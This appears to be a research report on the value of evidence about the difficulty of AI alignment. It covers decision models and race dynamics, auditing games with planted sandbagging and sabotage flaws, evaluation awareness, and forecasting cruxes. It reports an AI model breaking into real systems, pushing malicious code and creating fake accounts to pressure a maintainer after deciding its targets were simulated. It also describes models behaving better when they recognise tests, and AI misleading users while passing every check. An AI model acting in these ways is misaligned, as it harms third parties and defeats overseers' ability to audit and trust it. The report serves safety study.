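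Guest and colleagues describe two ways this could happen with AI. A *false sense of security* is a mistaken belief that a system, or AI in general, is safe, much like overrating a test. In a *dangerous valley*, alignment work makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen even if nobody is mistaken.

Such a valley can be wide, as it is for the developer with a threshold of 0.5. At a probability of 0.6, this developer delays and society expects 68 points. If research lowers the probability to 0.45, the developer proceeds and society expects only 55. Society ends up better off than at the start only if research lowers the probability below 0.32.

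*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* adds competition to the argument. Cautious labs may turn down very profitable contracts on safety grounds and so have less money to invest, while financial pressure may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. Others worry about misuse, since a malicious owner can also control a better-aligned system more easily. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini gives reasons to doubt that this risk makes alignment progress harmful overall.

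The argument works only for a developer whose estimate of the danger is just above its own threshold, and only if the research lowers that estimate to just below it. If a developer at p = 0.4 already plans to proceed, lowering its risk to 0.3 simply gains society 10 points. Most companies already building frontier models at close to full speed are in this group. The research is more likely to do harm when a company is holding back a model until it seems safe, as OpenAI did with the one it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. The general form of the argument also proves too much, since it would imply that most safety work on cars, aircraft and power stations was harmful.

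Where the valley is real, the problem is who decides on release, and withholding research is a poor way to fix it. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let regulators block a release riskier than society is willing to accept, and stronger security so that reckless groups can't steal a model. To guard against a false sense of security, they suggest outside auditors and keeping the ability to reverse a bad release. They are confident that with such measures alignment work remains very beneficial overall. Their confidence seems justified if governments adopt something like the licences. Without the licences, whether it is justified depends on how many developers are waiting near their thresholds.

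### When rivals react

Information can also be worth much more to the person who has it than to everyone together. In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone owns the same claims on next year's corn, 200 units if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. Someone who secretly learns which will happen can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading on it, or to 10.88 by speculating with all their wealth. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The person with the secret therefore gains only at other people's expense. Public information has social value when people can use it to change what they produce, as developers can by changing their plans.

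AI developers could face a similar conflict. Suppose two developers are delaying, which gives each of them 80 points if alignment is easy. If both proceeded, each would get 100, but if only one proceeded, it would get 120 and the other would get 50. A developer that secretly learned alignment was easy would therefore gain 40 points by proceeding, while the pair would gain only 10. Publishing the finding would gain the pair 40 points, but the developer that made it would get only 20, so it would prefer to keep the finding secret.

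Disagreement can also lead people to spend too much on research. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society information worth $5. Several owners, each sure of having the fastest horse, might still pay for it together. Something similar could happen with a study of how hard alignment is. Someone who gives the hard world a probability of 0.9 should value certainty at no more than 2 points for guiding their own choice. But if they expect an alarm from the strong test to stop developers who give the hard world a probability of 0.2 and are proceeding, they would value the test at about 43 points.

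Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team wins. The less safety the winner keeps, the more likely a disaster is. One case has two teams that regard losing as just as bad as a disaster, and skill that varies by up to twice the speed a team gains by giving up all safety. In that case, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any skill level, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to give up safety.

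This result is about information on capabilities. The model doesn't represent how hard alignment is, so it doesn't show that learning the difficulty would be dangerous. Even for capabilities, the result depends on how reliably the leading team wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model. They find that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, which makes public knowledge less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

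Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bears more directly on difficulty. If a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, whoever caused it, it appears in all their payoffs and cancels out of their decisions. In the two-developer example, if one developer is certain to proceed, the other gets 0 in the hard world whatever it does, so its loss from proceeding there falls from 60 to 0. Proceeding is then its best choice at any probability of the hard world below 1, so learning whether the world is hard is worth nothing to it. Tan concludes that even "warning shots", disasters too small to end humanity, would not stop the race.

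Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a state will find a moratorium in its own interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. They model states choosing between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the region of the model they call the Trust world, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each fears that the other will race. The conclusions differ mainly because Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will keep accelerating, while Roussel and colleagues treat the rival's choice as still open and ask which pairs of choices would be stable.

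If the rival will delay as long as its competitor does, information has value again, but delay requires a higher probability of the hard world. With the payoffs above, proceeding alone is tempting unless that probability is above 0.4, compared with 0.25 for a single decision maker. From a prior of 0.2, an alarm from the strong test would raise the probability to 0.67, which is enough to make mutual delay stable, but an alarm from the weak test would raise it only to 0.27. Tan proposes sharing the prize to reduce the pressure to race. If that lowered the lone winner's score from 120 to 100, the threshold would return to 0.25.

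Even when evidence is strong enough to make a pause stable, developers may still race, because racing is also stable if each expects the other to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gets the same result in a model of two profit-seeking firms. A higher risk of disaster and faster progress on safety both make it easier for the firms to sustain a slower pace, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances at nearly the maximum speed of AI development. Proof that alignment is hard would be most valuable to developers that could already check whether their rivals had stopped.

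## How well do tests on today's models reveal the difficulty of aligning later ones?

The strong test in the worked examples raises an alarm in 80% of hard worlds and only 10% of easy ones. No laboratory has a test like that. Laboratories can examine the models they have already built, but inferring the difficulty of alignment from the results takes two separate judgements. The first is whether the result shows what today's model is really like, since auditors could miss a serious flaw. The second is whether today's model shows what it will take to align a far more capable one, since auditors could be right that today's model is well aligned even in a world where the same methods will fail on its successors.

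Researchers measured the accuracy of audits in several experiments in 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence about how well results from today's models predict the difficulty of aligning later ones.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

To learn how often audits miss flaws, researchers need models with known flaws, so they plant them. In an *auditing game*, a red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran an early one in 2025, with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

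Four teams and one model make a small sample, and it is hard to enlarge. As *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes, people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the same audit, and expert auditors vary in skill. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human team with an AI agent and planted 14 behaviours across 56 models. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious in any conversation, while others appear only in certain settings, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counts as a success if any guess is right.

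The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the target model, and in 58.0% with the best of 12 additional tools. That tool has a helper model write many different opening passages for the target to continue, which can bring out things the target has learned not to say in a chat. Some tools lowered the success rate. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

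How the behaviours were planted mattered as much as the tools. Models were easiest to audit when they had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then been trained fairly lightly against confessing. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of these models, but with only 22.2% of those that had learned from example conversations and had then been trained more strongly against confessing. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future models. The sensitivity of a real audit could therefore be near either figure, or outside the range between them.

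All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures hits but not false alarms. False alarms were the main problem in a game that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran with two partner organisations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team of auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests of their abilities. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two underperformers but also flagged all three harmless models.

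In a second round of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also retrain the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore an underperformer's full ability, which would help in removing the problem. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. In the first round, the team was more likely to flag a harmless model than an underperformer, so a flag was, if anything, evidence that a model was harmless. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, counting those in a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

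Anthropic's own procedure did much better against easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the five, and a researcher who does this job before real releases had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly and estimated a chance above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company.

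The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of conversations. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did, which Treutlein and colleagues name as the main limitation of the work.

A perfect score on five models is weak evidence about error rates. An audit that caught 70% of saboteurs and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models would still get all five right about 22% of the time. People also do badly when they audit records of research instead of models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 human auditors were barely better than chance at telling sabotaged experiments from honest ones.

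### Planted flaws and natural ones

These hit rates apply to deliberately planted flaws. Flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training could plausibly be easier or harder to find.

Planted flaws usually come from brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops gradually may be spread more thinly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this by planting flaws in 61 small models with seven methods. Tools that read a model's internal activity were often worse at finding flaws mixed into its regular training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, than flaws added afterwards. Models that showed the same behaviour equally strongly still differed a lot in how readable it was from their internal activity.

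Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. That training had rewarded a bare yes or no, and one of the models gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, which left an auditor with less evidence. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. One common tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability, so an audit that fails on a damaged model might have worked on an undamaged one.

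The red team's skill also matters. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason in writing about whether to do so. A model that picked up the habit by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning. Accidental flaws also don't come surrounded by decoys, although a capable model might add some to hide a flaw.

The record on natural flaws is short and not encouraging. In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's audits before release had given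 no sign of misalignment this severe.

Before the incidents, the auditors had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. When they built one afterward, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, so the flaw was easy to find once they knew what to look for. Auditing games partly hide how hard it is to know this, because the blue team starts with a rough idea of the problem. Treutlein's auditor knew that some of the models might be sabotaging Anthropic, but before the release of Mythos 5, nobody knew to search for a habit of explaining away evidence that the internet was real.

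A real audit might therefore be less sensitive than the games suggest, and how much less would depend on the auditors' imagination. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit also loses sensitivity if the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, and models in 2026 often recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, reports more signs of this evaluation awareness, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had already found higher rates of it when testing the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.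 Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a fuller account of its limits, which cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it recognizes a test. Anthropic (2026) trained a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the tool revealed that the model was aware of being tested when it hadn't said so. The same review describes research in which models scored as safer on benchmarks after training on texts about evaluation design, which suggests that a better score can come from knowing more about tests.

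When a model thinks a situation is fake, its good and bad behaviour are not equally hard to interpret. UK AISI had to interpret bad behaviour of this kind in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and the model did something harmful after telling itself that the situation was fake. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

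Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since being quick to believe that its victims are imaginary makes a model dangerous.

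Good behaviour is much harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed the test more often. Either explanation would produce the same scores, but only better training would make the models safer outside the test.

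In economic theory, testing can work under some conditions even on a system that wants to deceive. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a model by Chen and colleagues in which the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks, has an imperfect memory, and faces enough tests. A misaligned system then either slips up and gets caught or always behaves well for fear of being caught. People are safe in both cases, but in the second they never find out that the system is misaligned, and they stay safe only as long as later systems remain unable to spot a test. UK AISI raises a related worry about its own methods, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

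Auditors can make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real users' conversations and looking at what a new model does in them. The May and June review reports that this measures misbehaviour more accurately. It helps more with ordinary situations than with rare and dangerous ones, which few users will have created.

### From today's models to far more capable ones

Even if auditors overcame all this and could say with certainty whether today's model was aligned, they would still have to ask how far its good behaviour extends.

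Part of the question is whether good behaviour carries over from one situation to another in the same model. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling a particular test raised its score on that test but did not improve its results on separate audits. Other training had wider effects. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas hardly ever misbehaved in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

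These results are evidence for the easy world, because they show that known methods can produce good behaviour well outside the training examples. They also show how a test can become uninformative. Once a developer trains on cases like those in the test, the model will probably score well whether or not it behaves well elsewhere, so a high score should hardly change anyone's mind.

Later findings at the company are mixed. Anthropic reports substantial progress on an older set of tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but its researchers found other concerning behaviour when they searched widely through new simulated workplaces. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

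Knowing how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations does not establish how a much more capable successor will behave. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI and now at the research organisation Resolution, discussed this problem with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. Irving said that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects a "phase shift" when models overtake the people supervising them, and none of today's data comes from after that shift.

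Irving distrusts generalisation partly because of his own experience training models. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a system that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems. Irving recalls arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, who thought developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving grants that generalisation improves as models get better, but he thinks companies rely on it too heavily, because a serious enough alignment failure, unlike a disappointing capabilities result, may leave no chance to try again.

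Sparrow is only an anecdote about a weak model, and developers today would probably find and correct a fault like that quickly. But it illustrates why the loss of supervision matters. Irving's team could read the poems and see that they were bad. *Friend or Foe* gives a simple example of how an AI could pass every check people can make and still mislead them about the rest. A doctor knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients, and asks an AI how this relates to a newly measured trait that 40% of patients have. In the worst case, the patients with the trait are exactly the ones who need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Two-thirds of the other 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the doctor knows. The doctor then treats all the patients without the trait, none of whom need it.

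There is a good argument, though, that researchers can test theories of failure on systems weaker than people, and the case for studying difficulty first relies on it. The causes that pessimists blame don't require a system cleverer than its overseers. For example, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards, or it may learn that it benefits from deceiving its overseer. Researchers can even imitate people losing the ability to supervise a more capable system by having a small model oversee a larger one.

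Irving accepts some of this argument. Resolution plans to combine scaled-down experiments with mathematical models of the problems that arise above human level, because experiments on today's frontier models can only test systems weaker than a superintelligence. He hopes to show, for instance, that one family of training methods works and another runs into a particular obstacle. Such a result would provide evidence about later models that no audit of a current one could.

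Experiments on small systems are much better at establishing danger than safety. If a predicted failure appears in a small system, the mechanism is real, though the failure might still be easy to fix. If it doesn't appear, the theory could be wrong, or the system could be too weak to show it. Such experiments are therefore likely to resemble the quiet test, which is useful to someone who plans to proceed but of little use to someone already delaying. The evidence would be stronger if the mechanism first appeared at a predictable size as systems were scaled up, because researchers could extrapolate from it.

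### What two uncertain steps leave of the value

The base example can show how much value the two steps take away. The numbers are again invented. Suppose today's models are misaligned with probability 0.7 in the hard world and 0.2 in the easy world. The first probability is below 1 because misalignment might appear only in later models even if alignment is hard, and the second is above 0 because developers might have been careless so far even if alignment is easy.

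Someone at p = 0.2 plans to proceed. If they learned for certain whether today's models were misaligned, and delayed if so, they would avoid a loss of 60 points in 14% of cases and lose 20 points by delaying unnecessarily in 16%. On these assumptions, even a flawless audit of today's models would be worth only 8.4 − 3.2 = 5.2 points, compared with 12 for learning the difficulty itself.

A real audit makes mistakes. Give it the accuracy of the strong test, but for detecting misalignment in today's models: it catches 80% of misaligned ones and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. Each world then produces alarms of both kinds:

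chance of an alarm in the hard world = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

chance of an alarm in the easy world = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

With these figures in place of sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, the audit is worth 7.08 − 3.84 = 3.24 points, compared with 8 for the strong test when it measured difficulty directly.

| What the person learns | Chance of bad news in the hard world | Chance of bad news in the easy world | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.4 |
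|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard alignment is | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Whether today's models are misaligned | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| The result of the audit | 0.59 | 0.24 | 3.24 | 0 |

Someone who puts the probability of the hard world at 0.4 is already delaying and gains nothing from the audit. Even a clean result lowers that probability only to 0.26, just above the threshold for delaying, so they still delay.

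The value falls at each step because each signal is a garbling of the one before it, an effect the statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by adding random errors that don't depend on the true state of the world. Whether today's models are misaligned is a garbled report of how hard alignment is. The audit result is a garbled report of whether those models are misaligned, with errors in 20% of the cases where they are and 10% of the cases where they aren't.

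Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as valuable as another to every decision maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning a copy with random errors added. One direction of the proof is simple. Someone who knew the true state of today's models could add random errors at the audit's error rates and act on the result, which would serve them as well, on average, as having the audit. Since they could also act on the true state directly, knowing it can't be worth less than the audit. So adding another uncertain step between the evidence and the question can't raise the evidence's value, and may lower it.

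The other half of the theorem explains some disagreements about which test is best. If neither of two tests is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision. Neither the quiet test nor the one that raises alarms easily is a garbling of the other, so the people at 0.2 and 0.4 can rank them in opposite orders and both be right.

With the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the value of any audit to the person at 0.2 reduces to a short formula:

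value = the larger of 0 and 5.2 × hit rate − 9.2 × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of misaligned models that the audit catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of aligned models that it flags. A false alarm is the worse mistake, because if today's models are aligned, alignment is probably easy and delay is probably a waste. An audit that catches 80% of misaligned models has no value if it also flags more than about 45% of aligned ones. In the first round of the UK AISI game, the blue team flagged every harmless model it saw.

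*AuditBench* gives hit rates but not the false-alarm rate that the same formula needs. If we guess a false-alarm rate of 5%, an audit with the default hit rate of 35.5% would be worth about 1.4 points, and one with the best tool's 58.0% would be worth about 2.6. These figures are rough because naming a behaviour within ten guesses is not quite the same as raising an alarm.

The audit loses value quickly if models can tell when they are being tested. If misaligned models recognised half of all tests and behaved well in them, the hit rate would fall from 80% to 40% and the audit's value from 3.24 to 1.16 points. The loss would be greater if models hid their flaws better in the hard world than in the easy one, which is plausible because hidden flaws are part of what would make alignment hard. Suppose the audit catches 80% of misaligned models in the easy world but only 40% in the hard one. The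 chance of an alarm is then 0.24 in the easy world and 0.31 in the hard one. These are too close for an alarm to change the plan, so the audit is worth nothing. Someone who had measured the hit rate on easily caught models would still value the audit at 3.24 points, and that mistake can do real harm if they were already delaying.

Here the audit's errors depend on the world, so its result is no longer a garbling of the model's true state. The same condition can also fail in a helpful way, because researchers can learn about difficulty without reaching a verdict on today's models. For instance, they can record how much work it took to remove a fault, or whether the repair held up in audits that the developers hadn't trained for. *Teaching Claude Why* provides evidence of this kind, and a successful test of a theory about why alignment fails would too. The limit of 5.2 points applies only to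 audits that reveal just whether current models are aligned, and research into causes could be worth more.

Better audits cannot make up for a weak link between today's models and later ones. If today's models had a 0.9 probability of being misaligned in the hard world and 0.1 in the easy one, the same imperfect audit would be worth about 6 points, more than a perfect audit is worth with the original probabilities. If Evan Hubinger is right that current models would look much the same in either world, the probabilities might be 0.25 in the hard world and 0.2 in the easy one. Even a perfect audit would then be worth nothing at p = 0.2.

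Each generation of models in between adds another step to the prediction. Suppose today's models predict the next generation only as well as the next generation predicts the difficulty, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 each time. The value of certainty about today's models then falls from 5.2 to 1.8 points, and the value of the audit falls from 3.24 to about 0.9. Developers who hope to use each model to help align its successor depend on such a chain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies a danger in it that remains even if no model sabotages the work. Researchers who can't find a way to align the next model at least know it, but if their case for its safety contains errors that neither they nor their AI systems notice, they go ahead believing they have succeeded.

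Nobody has measured how sensitive any test is to the difficulty of alignment. Auditing games measure the chance of catching a planted flaw, and that chance varies by a factor of two or more depending on how the researchers planted the flaw. No experiment supports the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, because such an experiment would have to count misaligned models in a collection of worlds, some where alignment is known to be hard and some where it is known to be easy. People can only give their own estimates of how likely today's results would be in each kind of world.

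## What have published estimates found?

Two studies have estimated something like a value of information, but neither calculated an EVPI for how hard alignment is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people what news would change their minds about the danger from AI. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculated what a regulator could save by knowing more about how well safety research works.

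### Eight weeks of trying to change minds

In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group did much to persuade the other, and some readers suspected that they had hardly engaged with each other's arguments.

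*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views.

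The sceptics and the concerned group both forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

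Participants spent much of their time looking for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 candidates and collected forecasts on a few dozen. For each of these, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

The question that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of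 a yes, but a yes would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance of a yes, but their forecast would differ by only about two percentage points between a yes and a no.

A question can resolve a disagreement between two forecasters if they expect different answers but would make the same forecast given each answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at under 1% if it didn't, so they will agree once they know whether that growth happened.

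The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that such questions are rare, because people who shared one would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't always true, but the real participants were not much like them. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Except on the METR question, news that would change one group's views a lot would usually leave the other's unchanged.

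### A score for changes in belief

Rosenberg and colleagues gave each crux a score that they call its "value of information" (VOI). If U is the catastrophe and c is a yes to the crux, the formula is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(q, r) = q × log(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Forecasters often score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. D(q, r) is how much a person can expect this score to improve if they move their forecast from r to q and q is right. The VOI is the average of this improvement over a yes and a no.

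Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that the crux resolves yes at 35%. A yes would raise her forecast to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her VOI is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve her expected score by 0.217, so the crux is about 2% as informative as knowing the outcome.

By this measure, the median sceptic's best crux was 9.53% as informative as knowing the outcome, and the median concerned participant's was 5.29%. The best crux could differ from person to person. No single question resolving by 2030 had a median score above about 2.4% for the concerned group or 1.2% for the sceptics.

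The formula has no actions or payoffs, so it measures changes in belief, not improvements in decisions. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical crux of each size, and the base example can show what such a crux would be worth to someone choosing between proceeding and delaying. The last two columns of the table are this report's calculation, not theirs, and treat each forecast as if it were p, the probability of the hard world.

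| Forecast now | Chance of a yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | Share of an oracle's information | EVSI | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (concerned) | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | about 5% | 3 | 15 |
| 20% (concerned) | 20% | 6.2% | 23.5% | about 4% | 0 | 12 |
| 1% (sceptic) | 20% | 3.4% | 0.4% | about 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

The second row is an invented variation on the first. The person at 25% is at the threshold for delaying, and a yes would be a good reason to proceed, so a crux that provides 5% of the information an oracle would provide has 20% of the value of certainty. The person at 20% already plans to proceed and would do so after either answer. The sceptic's crux has the highest score of the three but no value, because no answer would bring their forecast near 25%.

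The sceptic's result depends heavily on the threshold. For someone who counts future generations and thinks that delay carries a 1% risk of extinction from another cause, the threshold is about 1%. At that threshold, the same crux would be worth nearly half as much as certainty, because a yes would be a reason to delay and a no would be a reason to proceed. The institute's scores are a good guide to why people believe what they do, but funders would also need payoffs to use them to choose research.

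### The two medians in the base example

Using each group's final median as p gives an EVPI of 60 × 0.0012, or 0.07 points, for the sceptics and 60 × 0.2, or 12 points, for the concerned group. On these figures, learning how hard alignment is would be worth over 160 times as much to the concerned group as to the sceptics, though both would proceed without the information.

But a forecast of catastrophe is only a proxy for p, because it depends on factors other than the difficulty of alignment, such as the chance that people will delay. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard and that dangerous AI would take a long time to arrive. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Someone could think that today's alignment methods would probably fail and still give a very low chance of extinction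 by 2100.

The institute also asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods, and the gap between the two sides depends heavily on the forecast.

| Forecast used in place of p | Sceptics' median | EVPI | Concerned group's median | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.07 | 20% | 12 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 0.6 | 32% | 13.6 |
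| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 14 | 40% | 12 |

On the last line, certainty is worth slightly more to the sceptics, and both sides would delay. That line's outcomes include misuse and accidents as well as misalignment, so 30% and 40% aren't estimates of p either. The payoffs should also differ from line to line, because a disaster that some of humanity survives is less bad than extinction, and people have longer to prevent a disaster that is centuries away. The forecasts would be much more useful here if the institute had asked a direct question, such as whether known methods would keep very capable AI aligned if developers relied on them.

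Estimates also varied within each side, which the medians don't show. Five of the 11 concerned participants ended at 30% or more and would delay in the base example, while the other six ended at 20% or less and would proceed.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Participants made most of the crux forecasts in about ten minutes each. With only 11 people on each side, much of the ranking could be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the same people, and found that only a few questions near the top reliably kept their places. They did not ask how a participant would react to several surprising answers at once. Two or three cruxes together might change a decision that none of them could change alone, just as two runs of a very weak test can change a decision that one run cannot.

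The score also counts events that would change the danger itself. The concerned group's second-highest-scoring question for 2030, after whether alignment researchers would change their minds, was whether two major powers would be at war. The group's median participant would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 40% if so, but a war would reveal little about how hard alignment is. Another high-scoring question was whether researchers would find a solution to alignment that works in principle. The median concerned participant gave this a 5% chance and would lower their forecast of catastrophe to 2% if it happened. Part of that fall would come from having the solution, and the EVPI does not limit the value of that part. The sceptics also gave it a 5% chance, but a solution would not change their median forecast.

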